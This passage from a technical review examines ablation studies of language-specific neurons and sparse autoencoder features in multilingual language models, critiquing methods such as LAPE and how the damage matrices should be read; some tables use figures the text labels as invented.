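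LAPE's diagonal appeared in all four models, including BLOOM, whose training data is only 34% English, compared with 90% for LLaMA-2. The diagonal is therefore unlikely to be a by-product of English-heavy training. The clearest off-diagonal damage was between Chinese and Japanese.

Tang and colleagues asked LLaMA-2 70B, in Simplified Chinese, to imagine standing on top of Mount Everest and describe the experience. With the neurons for Simplified Chinese disabled, the model still described an excited climber on the summit, but in Traditional characters mixed with English phrases. It could apparently still process the question but had trouble writing the answer.

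Tang and colleagues also concluded that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language, while smaller models share more neurons between languages, but their counts don't support this. In LLaMA-2 7B, the sets for the seven languages have 5,024 members in total. LAPE keeps 1% of the model's neurons, or about 3,500, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.43 sets on average. The average rises to 1.49 in the 13B model and 1.51 in the 70B model. The conclusion may rest on the heatmaps, if the larger models showed less damage off the diagonal, but that could also mean that losing shared neurons affects a larger model less.

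### Adding neurons that several languages share

Tang and colleagues' sets mix single-language neurons with shared ones. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, using the revised LAPE score described earlier and counting the languages in which each neuron passes an activity threshold. They call a neuron "language-specific" if it passes in one language, "language-related" if it passes in several, and "general" if it passes in all ten.

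They tested two 7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned to solve maths problems in ten languages, including Swahili, Thai and Bengali. Disabling the neurons specific to one language mostly harmed that language. Disabling its related neurons as well harmed it more, with little effect on the other languages. A matrix restricted to single-language neurons may therefore understate how much a model depends on neurons associated with a language.

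The diagonal must be stronger partly because the second ablation disabled more neurons. In one of the models, the average non-English language had 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones, so disabling both groups removed more than four times as many neurons as the first ablation. The small damage off the diagonal is more informative, because every neuron added to the French set also fires often in at least one other language.

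Zhang and colleagues suggest that each language shares its related neurons fairly evenly with many others. If each of the 2,006 French neurons also belonged to one other language, and the nine others had equal shares, disabling them would remove only about 220 neurons from the German set, or 11% of it. If each also belonged to four other languages, disabling them would remove 44% of the German set. Small off-diagonal entries could therefore mean that any two languages share few neurons, or that a model can lose part of a language's set without much harm.

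The main matrices record accuracy on MGSM, a set of school-level maths problems in all ten languages. An answer counts only if the number is right and the model writes in the correct language, so a Thai problem solved correctly in English scores zero. A diagonal in accuracy could therefore come from the model switching languages rather than getting worse at maths. Zhang and colleagues also measured perplexity, which doesn't have this problem.

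The researchers chose the neurons using answers to the same maths problems, so some may respond to features of those problems. This risk is probably small, because 81% of the specific neurons and 92% of the related ones were the same when they repeated the selection on a different collection.

### Culture and topic

A neuron that seems specific to a language may instead respond to topics people often write about in that language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested this with six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) and their associated cultures. The study covered LLaMA-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

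The study chose language neurons by running LAPE on Wikipedia, then applied the same formula to about 10 million tokens of cultural text per culture, including proverbs, idioms, poetry and statements from values surveys. In Llama 3.1 8B, each selection kept about 4,600 neurons. On average, 57% of a culture's neurons were not in the set for its language, and the study calls these "pure culture" neurons.

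The matrices show the change in perplexity on a separate set of 100,000 tokens of cultural text for each culture. Disabling all of a culture's neurons did the most damage, followed by disabling only the pure culture neurons. The language neurons identified from Wikipedia therefore mattered less for this text, although the text presumably requires just as much knowledge of the language. Damage on other cultures' text was consistently small, and disabling random sets of neurons of similar size had a negligible effect.

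This suggests that the size of a diagonal entry depends on how closely the test text resembles the text used to choose the neurons, which supports the earlier concern about using Wikipedia for both.

However, the study doesn't fully separate culture from language. At least some of the cultural text is in the culture's own language (one example is a German sentence saying that family is important), so a neuron that fires on Persian proverbs but not on German ones may be responding to the Persian language rather than the culture. LAPE could have missed that neuron on Wikipedia text because the neuron's score fell just outside the lowest 1%, or because the neuron responds to poetic or informal Persian, which encyclopedias rarely contain. In either case, the study would classify it as a pure culture neuron.

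The study also measured damage only on cultural text. A better test would disable the pure culture neurons for Persian, then measure perplexity on ordinary Persian text and on English text about Iranian customs. If the neurons respond to culture rather than language, perplexity should rise more on the English text.

The effects of disabling two groups of neurons don't necessarily add up, so the pure culture neurons' 76% share of the damage also doesn't mean that the neurons shared by a culture and its language contribute only a quarter.

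### The weak English row

Zhang and colleagues found that disabling the English neurons had a negligible effect on English, and noted that this agrees with Tang and colleagues' results. An obvious explanation is that the English sets are small. The table shows how many neurons LAPE assigns to each language. The Llama 3.1 figures come from *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Mondal, Sen and colleagues, 2025), which used the same seven languages as Tang and colleagues.

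| Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 95 | 582 to 1,068 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 161 | 1,168 to 1,583 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 836 | 4,980 to 6,154 |
| BLOOM 7B | 445 | 551 to 2,823 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 888 to 1,404 |

Zhang and colleagues found the same imbalance with their own method. In one of their models, English had 46 specific and 603 related neurons, and this total was less than a quarter of the average for the other languages.

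The number of neurons in a set must matter to some extent. Disabling random groups of 95 neurons from LLaMA-2 7B's French set of 1,022 would show how much.

A language can have many neurons and still have a weak row in the matrix. Sarasua and Saralegi (2025), in *Hizkuntzetarako neurona espezifikoak LLMetan?* ("Language-specific neurons in LLMs?"), compared Llama 3.1 8B with Llama-eus-8B, a version trained further on Basque text. They applied LAPE to Basque, French, Spanish and English, using a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, apparently both to choose the neurons and to measure the damage. In the original model, disabling a language's neurons harmed that language most for Basque, French and Spanish, but not for English. In the adapted model, this was no longer true for Basque either, even though Basque still had more neurons than any other language and its count had fallen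 by only about 17%.

Sarasua and Saralegi suggest that a model spreads its knowledge of a main language over a very large number of neurons, so the neurons specific to that language contribute little. They call this a hypothesis that still needs testing.

The choice of unit offers a simpler explanation for the Basque result. Sarasua and Saralegi measured changes in raw perplexity. The same rise in loss adds less to perplexity when the baseline is lower, and training on Basque text should have lowered the Basque baseline. If it fell from 20 to 5, the same rise in loss would add only a quarter as much. The Basque row could then lose its dominance even if the model still depended on its Basque neurons just as much. Reporting the matrix as changes in loss would show whether this happened.

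The unit of measurement can't explain the English row in the same way, because *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measured loss and still found no measurable damage from disabling the English neurons that LAPE picked in Llama 3.1 8B.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the model has many English neurons but also uses nearly all of them for other languages. LAPE would discard such neurons. Le and Li's results fit this idea, since disabling CRANE's English neurons harmed the model's Vietnamese about as much as its English, in relative terms.

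Changes during training also fit the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their maths models to bring its answers in Chinese and German closer to its English ones, and average accuracy over the ten languages rose from 57.8% to 63.6%. On average, Chinese and German lost about 37 specific neurons and gained about 232 related ones. The other languages changed by similar amounts. The model therefore improved while relying more on shared neurons, although the neuron figures are counts of active neurons, not measurements of damage from ablation.

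It is hard to test whether the shared neurons are specifically English. Zhang and colleagues also disabled the general neurons along with each language's specific and related ones, but the general neurons are the same in every row, so this can't show what is special about English. If disabling them damaged all ten languages equally, one could describe them either as English neurons that the model uses for every language or as neurons unrelated to any particular language, because the matrix would look the same in both cases.

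The small number of neurons probably contributes to the weak English row, but LAPE's preference for neurons that are inactive in other languages seems more important. The distribution-based rule did find neurons that the model needs for English. A flat row from LAPE mainly shows that few of the neurons needed for a language are inactive in other languages.

### Perplexity and performance on tasks

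Mondal and colleagues asked whether language-specific neurons could help a model do better in languages with little training data. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B. They made matrices for Tang and colleagues' seven languages, and also for English and nine South Asian languages: Bengali, Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi, Urdu, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. They report that setting a language's neurons to zero raised perplexity significantly.

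They then fine-tuned the models on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it reads a passage and finds the answer to a question about it. The table shows the scores before and after setting the test language's LAPE neurons to zero. Scores are the percentage of answers that are correct for XNLI and that match the reference exactly for XQuAD.

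| Task and model | Vietnamese | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama 3.1 | 80.5 → 79.8 | 75.0 → 74.4 | 70.0 → 68.5 | – |
| XNLI, Mistral Nemo | 80.5 → 79.2 | 76.1 → 74.9 | 66.8 → 66.9 | – |
| XQuAD, Llama 3.1 | 41 → 32 | 38 → 23 | – | 56 → 33 |
| XQuAD, Mistral Nemo | 39 → 13 | 38 → 22 | – | 47 → 14 |

Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing the neurons did not significantly reduce task performance, even though it raised perplexity. This fits the XNLI results, where no score fell by more than 1.5 points, but every XQuAD score fell by between 9 and 33 points.

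They also argue that setting a neuron to zero may be a poor way to disable it, and that setting it to the 10th percentile of its normal values does more harm. Their results vary too much to support this as a general rule. In Llama 3.1, setting the Hindi neurons to their 10th percentile left the XQuAD score almost unchanged at 37, while zeroing them cut it to 23.

The neurons may matter more for producing words than for understanding them, which would explain the difference between the tasks. XNLI only requires choosing between three labels, while an XQuAD answer has to contain the right words in the right language. In Llama 3.1, about two thirds of the neurons in the seven languages' sets are in the last quarter of the layers, close to where the model chooses its next token. LAPE's neurons also made little difference to results on the multiple-choice exams in Le and Li's experiments.

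Exact matching exaggerates some of the damage. Llama 3.1's Chinese score fell by 23 points on exact matches, but on F1, which gives partial credit, it fell by 14, from 77.5 to 63.2. Mistral Nemo's F1 score on Vietnamese still fell from 74.6 to 45.0, too large a drop for small differences in wording to explain.

These experiments disabled only the neurons of the language under test, so they cover the diagonal of a task matrix but none of the other cells. Disabling the Vietnamese neurons might harm Hindi question answering as much as disabling the Hindi neurons does. Mondal and colleagues also tried a set of neurons chosen by another rule. This set barely overlapped with LAPE's, and zeroing it changed the XQuAD scores by at most 5 points. This suggests that the choice of neurons matters, but a random set matched for size would be a better control.

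Making the neurons more active didn't reliably help either. Mondal and colleagues set them to their mean or to a high value for the test language, and no XNLI score rose by a full point. XQuAD results were erratic. Setting the Chinese neurons in Llama 3.1 to their mean on Chinese Wikipedia text reduced exact matches from 56 to 10, while the same method raised the Hindi score from 38 to 40.

Fine-tuning the language neurons worked no better than fine-tuning random neurons. In Llama 3.1, the XNLI scores were within 0.2 points of each other. All the fine-tuned versions also updated the attention layers, which may already have learned what the task required.

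Mondal and colleagues suspect that the neurons serve several functions, so setting their activations to fixed values removes information the task needs. This is plausible. Either way, the lack of improvement doesn't contradict the perplexity matrices, because a model can depend on a neuron for Hindi without benefiting from a higher activation, especially if the neuron already responds appropriately to the text.

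### Changing the output language

These neurons should be easier to use for controlling which language a model writes in. When Tang and colleagues raised each language's neurons to their average activation in that language, LLaMA-2 70B answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%, and 97% of Vietnamese questions in Vietnamese, up from 60%. GPT-4 also scored the answers higher in five of the six languages.

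In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025), Xie, Kim and colleagues tried this under more realistic conditions. Four models trained to follow instructions answered questions and summarised news articles, with prompts that stated which language to answer in. For each of six languages, the researchers chose 2,000 neurons with Kojima and colleagues' method and set each one to its median activation in that language.

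Xie and colleagues report that answers in the wrong language became only 0.83% less common on average. The 48 results in their main table show a larger average drop, about 2.5 percentage points, but most of it comes from one model in one language. In BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions, wrong-language output in Japanese fell from 72% to 25% on the questions and from 85% to 46% on the summaries. Without those two results, the average drop is 0.8 points. Some results got worse, including those for the chat version of LLaMA-2 13B, which wrote 31% of its Chinese summaries in another language, up from 18%.

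The intervention usually made words in the right language more probable, but not probable enough for the model to choose them. Suppose the best Japanese token rises from a probability of 0.05 to 0.30, while an English token falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The loss on the Japanese token drops by 1.79 nats, a large improvement, but a model that always picks the most probable token still writes the English one. Similarly, ablation can raise perplexity a good deal without changing what the model writes. If two tokens are almost tied, however, a tiny change in probability can switch the answer to another language.

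The intervention also changed the content of the answers. Xie and colleagues scored the Japanese answers for similarity in meaning to a reference before and after the intervention. In Llama 3 8B, 16% of the answers changed language, but the content score changed noticeably for 37%, so at least 21% changed in content without changing language. About as many answers got worse as got better.

So neurons that distinguish Japanese text from text in other languages can also affect the meaning of an answer. But fixing the values of 2,000 random neurons might change the content just as much, and a control that did this would show whether the language neurons have any special connection to content. Kojima and colleagues' method also selects neurons whose activation is unusually low in the target language, so the result may not apply to the neurons LAPE selects.

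## What the matrices show for sparse autoencoder features

Disabling a neuron can worsen a model's performance in a language for reasons unrelated to language. For example, if a neuron responds both to French text and to dates in any language, zeroing it would raise the loss on Hindi sentences that contain dates, and the matrix would show damage off the diagonal. Deng and colleagues used SAE features partly to avoid this problem, since an SAE should represent French and dates as separate features.

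SAE features often give a strong diagonal, but some results report the off-diagonal entries only as an average, and the most detailed matrix has several weak rows.

### Removing two features at a time

Deng and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ten languages, using SAEs that other groups had trained on every layer. They projected out a language's top two features one layer at a time and measured the loss each time. Loss rose much more on the target language than on the others, and the size of the rise varied greatly between layers.

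Each run changed only one layer, so later layers may have rebuilt some of the missing information. The measured damage could therefore understate how much the model depends on a language's features as a whole. Deng and colleagues also compared the damage to the target language only with the damage to other languages, not with the damage from removing random features.

Their main figure has one value for the target language and one for the other languages combined. This can hide serious damage to a single language. Suppose that removing the Spanish features raises the loss by 0.90 nats on Spanish, 0.45 on Portuguese and 0.01 on each of the other eight languages. The average over the nine other languages is

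$$\frac{0.45 + 8 \times 0.01}{9} \approx 0.06$$

The damage to Spanish is 15 times the average damage to the other languages, but only twice the damage to Portuguese. Adding more unrelated languages would lower that average further without changing the features. Reporting the largest off-diagonal entry next to the average would show the damage to Portuguese.

Deng and colleagues do show separate results for a few languages in their joint ablation experiments. In some layers of Gemma 2 2B, removing both French features raised the loss on French by much more than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese, the joint effect was about equal to the sum. The two French features are probably redundant, so testing them one at a time would make the French row look too weak.

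However, Spanish and Japanese are weaker controls than they seem. The loss on Japanese hardly changed in any layer, so the effects of removing each French feature separately were bound to add up to roughly the effect of removing both. The loss on Spanish did rise in some layers, but removing the second French feature, which is also a top Spanish feature in some layers, may have caused nearly all of that increase. Removing the other French feature as well would then add little, and the joint effect would again match the sum. A better control would be a pair of features that have no special connection to Spanish but each noticeably raise the loss on it when removed.

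Deng and colleagues report similar results for Spanish and Thai features and in the other two models. They conclude that every language has features that work together in this way, which is a lot to infer from three languages.

### A matrix for 15 languages

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* has the most detailed SAE matrix, covering the 540 features that SAE-LAPE selected in Llama 3.2 1B. These features describe the output of the feed-forward blocks, whereas those used by Deng and colleagues describe the residual stream. The experiment suppressed each language's features with the constant push described earlier.

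The paper's main heatmap uses a scaling factor of −0.2, and its colours don't distinguish between perplexity increases above 1,000. An appendix gives the numbers for a weaker intervention, with a factor of −0.1. The table shows eight of the 15 rows. The changes in nats are calculated using the intact model's perplexities, which the paper lists in a separate table.

| Features suppressed | Own rise in perplexity | Largest other rise in perplexity | Own rise in nats | Largest other rise in nats |
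|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2.1 | 2.2 (Turkish) | 0.08 | 0.04 (Turkish) |
| French | 2.5 | 4.2 (Turkish) | 0.13 | 0.07 (Portuguese) |
| Italian | 65.2 | 3.7 (Turkish) | 1.43 | 0.16 (Bulgarian) |
| Spanish | 18.5 | 6.8 (Portuguese) | 0.55 | 0.22 (Portuguese) |
| Hindi | 20.8 | 27.4 (Turkish) | 1.13 | 0.50 (Bulgarian) |
| Korean | 103.1 | 3.7 (Turkish) | 1.27 | 0.07 (Japanese) |
| Russian | 1.0 | 2.2 (Korean) | 0.05 | 0.07 (Bulgarian) |
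| Chinese | 3.2 | 2.2 (Korean) | 0.06 | 0.09 (Thai) |

Whether several rows pass or fail depends on the unit. In raw perplexity, ten of the 15 rows are dominant. The German, French, Hindi and Russian rows fail, and English ties with Vietnamese at 0.8 in the English row. Turkish is the largest other entry in so many rows because the intact model has a perplexity of 61.5 on it, the highest of any language. In nats, the German, French and Hindi rows pass, and the English row passes narrowly with an entry of 0.02. The Russian row still fails. The Chinese row now fails too, because suppressing the Chinese features does more damage to Thai, which has a baseline perplexity of only 16.1, than to Chinese.

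In the Spanish row, the average hides the damage to Portuguese. The average rise over the other 14 languages is about 0.05 nats, a twelfth of the rise on Spanish, but the rise on Portuguese is 0.22 nats, about two fifths of the rise on Spanish.

Only eight columns are dominant. The English, German, French, Russian, Vietnamese, Japanese and Chinese columns fail because the loss on each of these languages rises more when the Hindi features are suppressed than when its own are. The Hindi row resembles the indiscriminate Hindi row in the invented matrix at the start of this report. Suppressing the Hindi features raises the loss most on Hindi, by 1.13 nats, but also raises it on the other languages by between 0.12 and 0.50 nats.

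Differences in the number of features may explain part of this. The paper lists 11 features for French, 13 for German, 18 for Italian, 22 for Korean, 24 for Chinese, 26 for Russian and 33 for Japanese. English and Spanish have fewer than most languages, so the remaining six, including Hindi, must average at least 58 each. But the counts can't explain all of it, since ablating the 22 Korean features damages Korean about 27 times as much as ablating the 26 Russian features damages Russian.

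The overall pattern is similar in Gemma 2 2B. With the same scaling factor, 13 of the 15 rows are dominant in raw perplexity. The exceptions are Hindi and, again, Russian. Suppressing the Hindi features raises perplexity slightly more on Chinese text than on Hindi text. Suppressing the Russian features raises it by 3.2 on Russian and 10.4 on Bulgarian.

To check for general disruption, the paper also suppressed features that were active in all 15 languages. With the stronger push of −0.2, this raised perplexity in Llama 3.2 1B by 2% to 8% in every language. Suppressing shared features therefore doesn't produce a diagonal, which suggests that the diagonal isn't simply an effect of pushing on SAE features. This control would be more convincing if it used as many features as each language's set and pushed them equally hard.

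Activating the features instead of ablating them gives further evidence that they carry information about the language. When the researchers activated the Portuguese features with a factor of +0.1, perplexity fell slightly on Portuguese but rose by 322.5 on Spanish. The model may have treated the Spanish text as Portuguese. An ablation matrix can't show this effect, because ablation only removes information about a language.

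### Features compared with neurons

The same paper applied the push to neurons chosen by LAPE and concluded that features have more isolated effects than those neurons. For example, suppressing the Hindi neurons in Llama 3.2 1B raised the loss by 0.05 nats on Hindi, the smallest increase in the row, and by 0.29 nats on Turkish, which has a different script and language family.

However, the push may overstate how much the model relies on a neuron. If a neuron is normally inactive on Turkish text, the push gives it an unusual negative value there, which may do damage even if the model doesn't use that neuron for Turkish. Tang and colleagues set neurons to zero, which largely avoids this problem, so this baseline doesn't contradict the clearer diagonals in their matrices.

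Suppressing features and neurons by the same scaling factor also does very different amounts of damage. Suppressing the Italian features raised perplexity on Italian by 65.2, but suppressing the Italian neurons raised it by only 1.8. It would be fairer to compare how isolated their effects are when both do equal damage to the target language.

Suppressing the German features raised perplexity on German by 2.1, close to the 1.8 rise from suppressing the German neurons. Across the other 14 languages, the average rise was 0.82 for features and 0.79 for neurons, so the features were hardly more selective. Suppressing the French features did more damage to French than suppressing the French neurons (2.5 against 1.6) and less to the other languages on average (1.7 against 2.3). SAE features therefore seem to have a real advantage in this experiment, but it varies by language.

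### From perplexity to accuracy

The paper also reports results for six of the languages on XWinograd, where the model must choose which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Guessing would score about 50%. The table shows accuracy in Llama 3.2 1B after suppressing each language's features in all layers, with a scaling factor of −0.2.

| Features suppressed | English | French | Japanese | Portuguese | Russian | Chinese |
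|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 65% | 60% | 66% | 60% | 64% |
| English | 52% | 49% | 53% | 52% | 54% | 49% |
| French | 81% | 65% | 61% | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Japanese | 52% | 47% | 52% | 50% | 56% | 49% |
| Portuguese | 51% | 42% | 52% | 52% | 54% | 48% |
| Russian | 58% | 52% | 53% | 51% | 56% | 57% |
| Chinese | 59% | 52% | 53% | 51% | 51% | 53% |

This matrix has no diagonal. Suppressing the French features does almost nothing, even on French, and suppressing any other set brings the model close to guessing in most languages. The result for the English features is particularly surprising, because suppressing them with the weaker push had little effect on perplexity.

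The effect of suppressing features probably depends on which layers they are in. When the researchers suppressed only the features in layers 3 to 13, no score changed by more than six percentage points, so most of the damage in the table seems to depend on features in the first three or last two layers. French has only one feature in those layers, compared with 11 for Chinese and 19 for Japanese. Those layers are close to the model's input and output, so a constant push on every token there may disrupt the answer whatever the language.

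The paper takes the negligible changes in the middle layers as a sign that language-specific features don't reliably affect task performance. This agrees with Mondal and colleagues' interpretation of their neuron results, but the test is small. The standard error of the French score is five points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

### Features chosen without comparing languages

*LangFIR* chooses features without comparing languages, so its results are a useful check on the SAE-LAPE matrix. Its ablation experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B in English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. In each layer, it projected out the two most active features that remained after filtering.

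The loss rose substantially on the target language and hardly at all on the others, except in the case of English, as mentioned earlier. The effects were generally larger in later layers, where the selected features were also much more active.

These results support those of Deng and colleagues, who used the same family of SAEs and removed features from the same model in the same way. Excluding features that are active in other languages apparently isn't necessary to get a strong diagonal. However, because both papers rely on these SAEs and the projection, their agreement can't rule out a problem with either.

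LangFIR also used its features to make models translate into a chosen language. Steering with a single feature worked well in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that one direction can carry much of the information about the output language. But an SAE may not be necessary to find one. A simpler method, DiffMean, takes the difference between the model's average activations in two languages. On a score that multiplies the percentage of outputs in the right language by translation quality, LangFIR averaged 21.8 across three models and DiffMean 20.5. LangFIR's practical advantage is that it doesn't need parallel text.

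### Language signals outside the features

An SAE matrix can only test parts of the model that the SAE has turned into features. *Language Defaults Before Content* provides evidence that some information about language lies outside those features. The study looked for sentences that Gemma 3 4B translated well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. It then copied the model's internal state from the successful run into the failing one.

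The researchers copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time. As controls, they used the vector from an unrelated sentence and the average vector over many successful runs. If the vector from an unrelated sentence works just as well, the copied vector must be supplying something other than the meaning of the sentence.

For pairs in which the successful translation was into English, copying the vector at layer 15 moved the failing output about 8 points closer to the English reference, on a 100-point scale of overlap in wording. Copying it at layer 16 moved the output 28.5 points closer, and a vector from an unrelated sentence did equally well, so the vector was apparently causing the model to write in English. At layer 17, the content began to matter too. On Belebele reading questions, accuracy was 22% when the vector for the same question was copied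 at layer 16 and 71% when it was copied at layer 17, while vectors from unrelated questions never raised accuracy much above 25%, the level of guessing. The model did not select a specific language other than English until about layer 24.

The study then looked for these signals in SAE features. The switch to English behaved like a single direction in the residual stream, but no small set of features could reproduce its effect. An ablation matrix built from features could therefore fail to show it.

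The later choice between related target languages gave the opposite result. SAE features distinguished the languages clearly, but changing those features at the last token didn't change the output language. This is compatible with the ablation results, because Deng and colleagues and LangFIR removed features at every token. The model may read the language from earlier tokens, in which case changing the last one would have little effect. The result still shows that a feature can identify a language at a position where changing it doesn't affect the model's choice.

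### What the SAE leaves out or splits up

An SAE never reproduces the model's activations exactly. *Language Defaults Before Content* measures how well it does with

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

where $x$ is the original vector and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's copy. If $x$ has a length of 100 and the difference between the two has a length of 30, the fidelity is 0.70. The missing part may contain information about the language, but no experiment on the features alone can remove it deliberately.

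In the ablation experiments, the researchers subtract a direction from the original vector instead of replacing the vector with the SAE's copy, so reconstruction error doesn't cause the damage on the diagonal. It mainly makes small entries hard to interpret, because the model may still have information after the ablation that the SAE's copy leaves out.

The SAE's training data also affects which features exist. For Llama 3.2 1B, 74% of the training documents were in English, and the rest were in German, French, Spanish and Italian. The other ten languages in the matrix were not officially part of the data, yet they have more features than the five that were. As with English, the likely reason is that the SAE splits the languages most common in its training data into narrow features, which SAE-LAPE then discards.

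This probably weakens the rows for the main training languages, but it can't explain why the Italian and Spanish rows are strong, since both languages were in the data, or why the Russian and Chinese rows are weak, since neither was. Deng and colleagues also used SAEs trained without a carefully chosen multilingual dataset, and recommend training on better multilingual text.

The English features that remain can also be specialised. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, one is most active on conversation and storytelling, and another on formal or factual writing. Suppressing the conversational feature might do little damage on FLORES+, which is mostly informative prose, but a lot on transcripts of phone calls. A weak row could therefore reflect the style of the test text.

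Removing a fixed number of features makes this problem worse. If one language depends on two broad features and another depends on 20 narrow ones, removing the top two for each language would remove both of the first language's features but only a tenth of the second's. Plotting damage against the number of features removed would help to distinguish a language that depends on a few features from one that depends on many.

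## Related languages and the choice of test languages

The choice of languages affects both which neurons researchers select and what damage they can detect. Adding one closely related language can reverse the conclusion. For example, if a model uses its Swedish neurons for Danish too, those neurons will look specific to Swedish unless researchers also test Danish.

### Adding Danish to the list

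Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Swedish tokens and on 2% of tokens in each of three unrelated languages, Turkish, Thai and Swahili. The rates add up to 0.66, so Swedish has a share of 0.909 and each of the others has 0.030. The entropy of these shares is about 0.40 nats, far below the maximum of 1.39 for four languages.

If Danish is added to the list and the neuron also fires on 60% of Danish tokens, Swedish and Danish each have a share of 0.476 and the other three languages have 0.016 each. The neuron's entropy score more than doubles, to 0.90 nats, although its behavior has not changed. The maximum possible entropy rises only to 1.61 nats.

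LAPE assigns the neuron to both languages if 0.90 is still within its cut-off, the lowest 1% of scores, and otherwise to neither. The table shows invented figures, in nats, for the Swedish row in each case.

| How researchers chose the Swedish neurons | Swedish text | Danish text | Turkish text | Thai text | Swahili text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish not in the list, no Danish column | 1.10 | – | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
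| Same neurons, Danish column added | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Danish in the list, shared neurons kept | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Danish in the list, shared neurons dropped | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Adding the Danish column cuts the ratio of the diagonal entry to the largest other entry from about 28 to 1.2. Dropping the shared neurons raises it to 5, but the damage to Swedish almost disappears. The model in this example needs many neurons for Swedish, but it needs nearly all of them for Danish too. A reader who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that it needs few neurons for Swedish.

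Mondal and colleagues name this dependence on the language list as a limitation of LAPE. Their alternative counts how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile and, like LangFIR, doesn't compare languages. Researchers still need a Danish column to find out whether disabling the Swedish set harms Danish.

The list of languages has a large effect on the neuron sets found in real models. Using seven languages, Mondal and colleagues found more than 1,000 LAPE neurons each for French and Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) used 21 languages and reports 269 for French and 298 for Spanish in the same model. The two studies also used different text, which may explain part of the gap.

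### How many neurons related languages share

Gurgurov and colleagues' list includes seven Germanic languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the Swedish neurons are also Danish neurons. The two sets share 290 neurons, reported as 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, reported as 76.5% and 59.0%. These percentages may be slightly too high. An appendix lists 420 neurons for Swedish and 431 for Danish, which would make the shares 69% and 67%. Its counts for Dutch and Afrikaans would make their shares 69% and 55%.

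The 21 sets have 10,074 members in total. LAPE keeps about 4,590 neurons in this model, so each neuron belongs to 2.2 sets on average, compared with about 1.5 in Tang and colleagues' seven-language study. The sets for related languages also overlap more than those for unrelated ones in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, which covers 12 languages.

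To predict damage from such counts, it helps to use a measure that depends on direction. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) defines the overlap between the sets $N_x$ and $N_y$ as

$$\text{overlap}(x,y) = \frac{|N_x \cap N_y|}{|N_y|}$$

Disabling language $x$'s neurons also removes a share of language $y$'s neurons when the two sets overlap. According to the appendix counts, disabling the Dutch neurons removes 55% of the Afrikaans set, and disabling the Afrikaans neurons removes 69% of the Dutch set. If all neurons mattered equally, the larger of the pair's two off-diagonal entries would be in the Afrikaans row and the Dutch column. Gurgurov and colleagues don't report an ablation matrix, so this remains a prediction.

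Some evidence suggests that shared neurons produce off-diagonal damage. Disabling more French neurons in LLaMA-2 70B harmed its Spanish, and the two languages share a top SAE feature in some layers of Gemma 2 2B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied LAPE to programming languages. For some of them, disabling a language's own neurons did not raise perplexity most on that language, and the paper suggests that these neurons are more widely shared.

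But the amount of overlap between two languages' neurons doesn't determine how much changing one language's neurons affects the other. Rahmanisa and colleagues found a strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, yet strongly amplifying one language's neurons did not lower perplexity on the other. Amplifying the French neurons, however, did lower perplexity on English. Ablation could have a different effect from amplification, so an ablation matrix could still show a strong link between Indonesian and Malay.

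Overlap figures from different selection methods are not comparable. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* chose 1,000 neurons per language in Llama 3 8B by how far each one moves the model's internal state towards the typical state for that language, a rule that allows languages to share neurons. The paper measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two sets combined. For neurons in the later layers, the index was 0.51 for Dutch and Italian. The index calculated from Gurgurov and colleagues' counts for Swedish and Danish is almost the same, 0.52, although those two languages are much more closely related.

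*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found an overlap of 0.37 between Japanese and Korean, compared with 0.26 between Japanese and Italian and 0.23 between Japanese and Dutch. It takes this as evidence that the neurons are partly specific to language families. These four languages are a poor test of that, because Dutch and Italian belong to different branches of Indo-European but share an alphabet, and most linguists do not accept that Japanese and Korean belong to one family. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* has a similar problem, because its example of a family with high overlap is Spanish, French and English, which all use the Latin alphabet.

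### Crossing relatedness with script

To separate the two causes, researchers can choose language pairs that differ in one respect at a time. The table gives a pair for each combination, with an invented value for how much ablating the parts associated with either language reduces the model's performance in the other.

| | Same script | Different scripts |
|---|---|---|
| **Related** | Spanish and Portuguese: 0.60 | Hindi and Urdu: 0.45 |
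| **Unrelated** | French and Vietnamese: 0.15 | Thai and Finnish: 0.05 |

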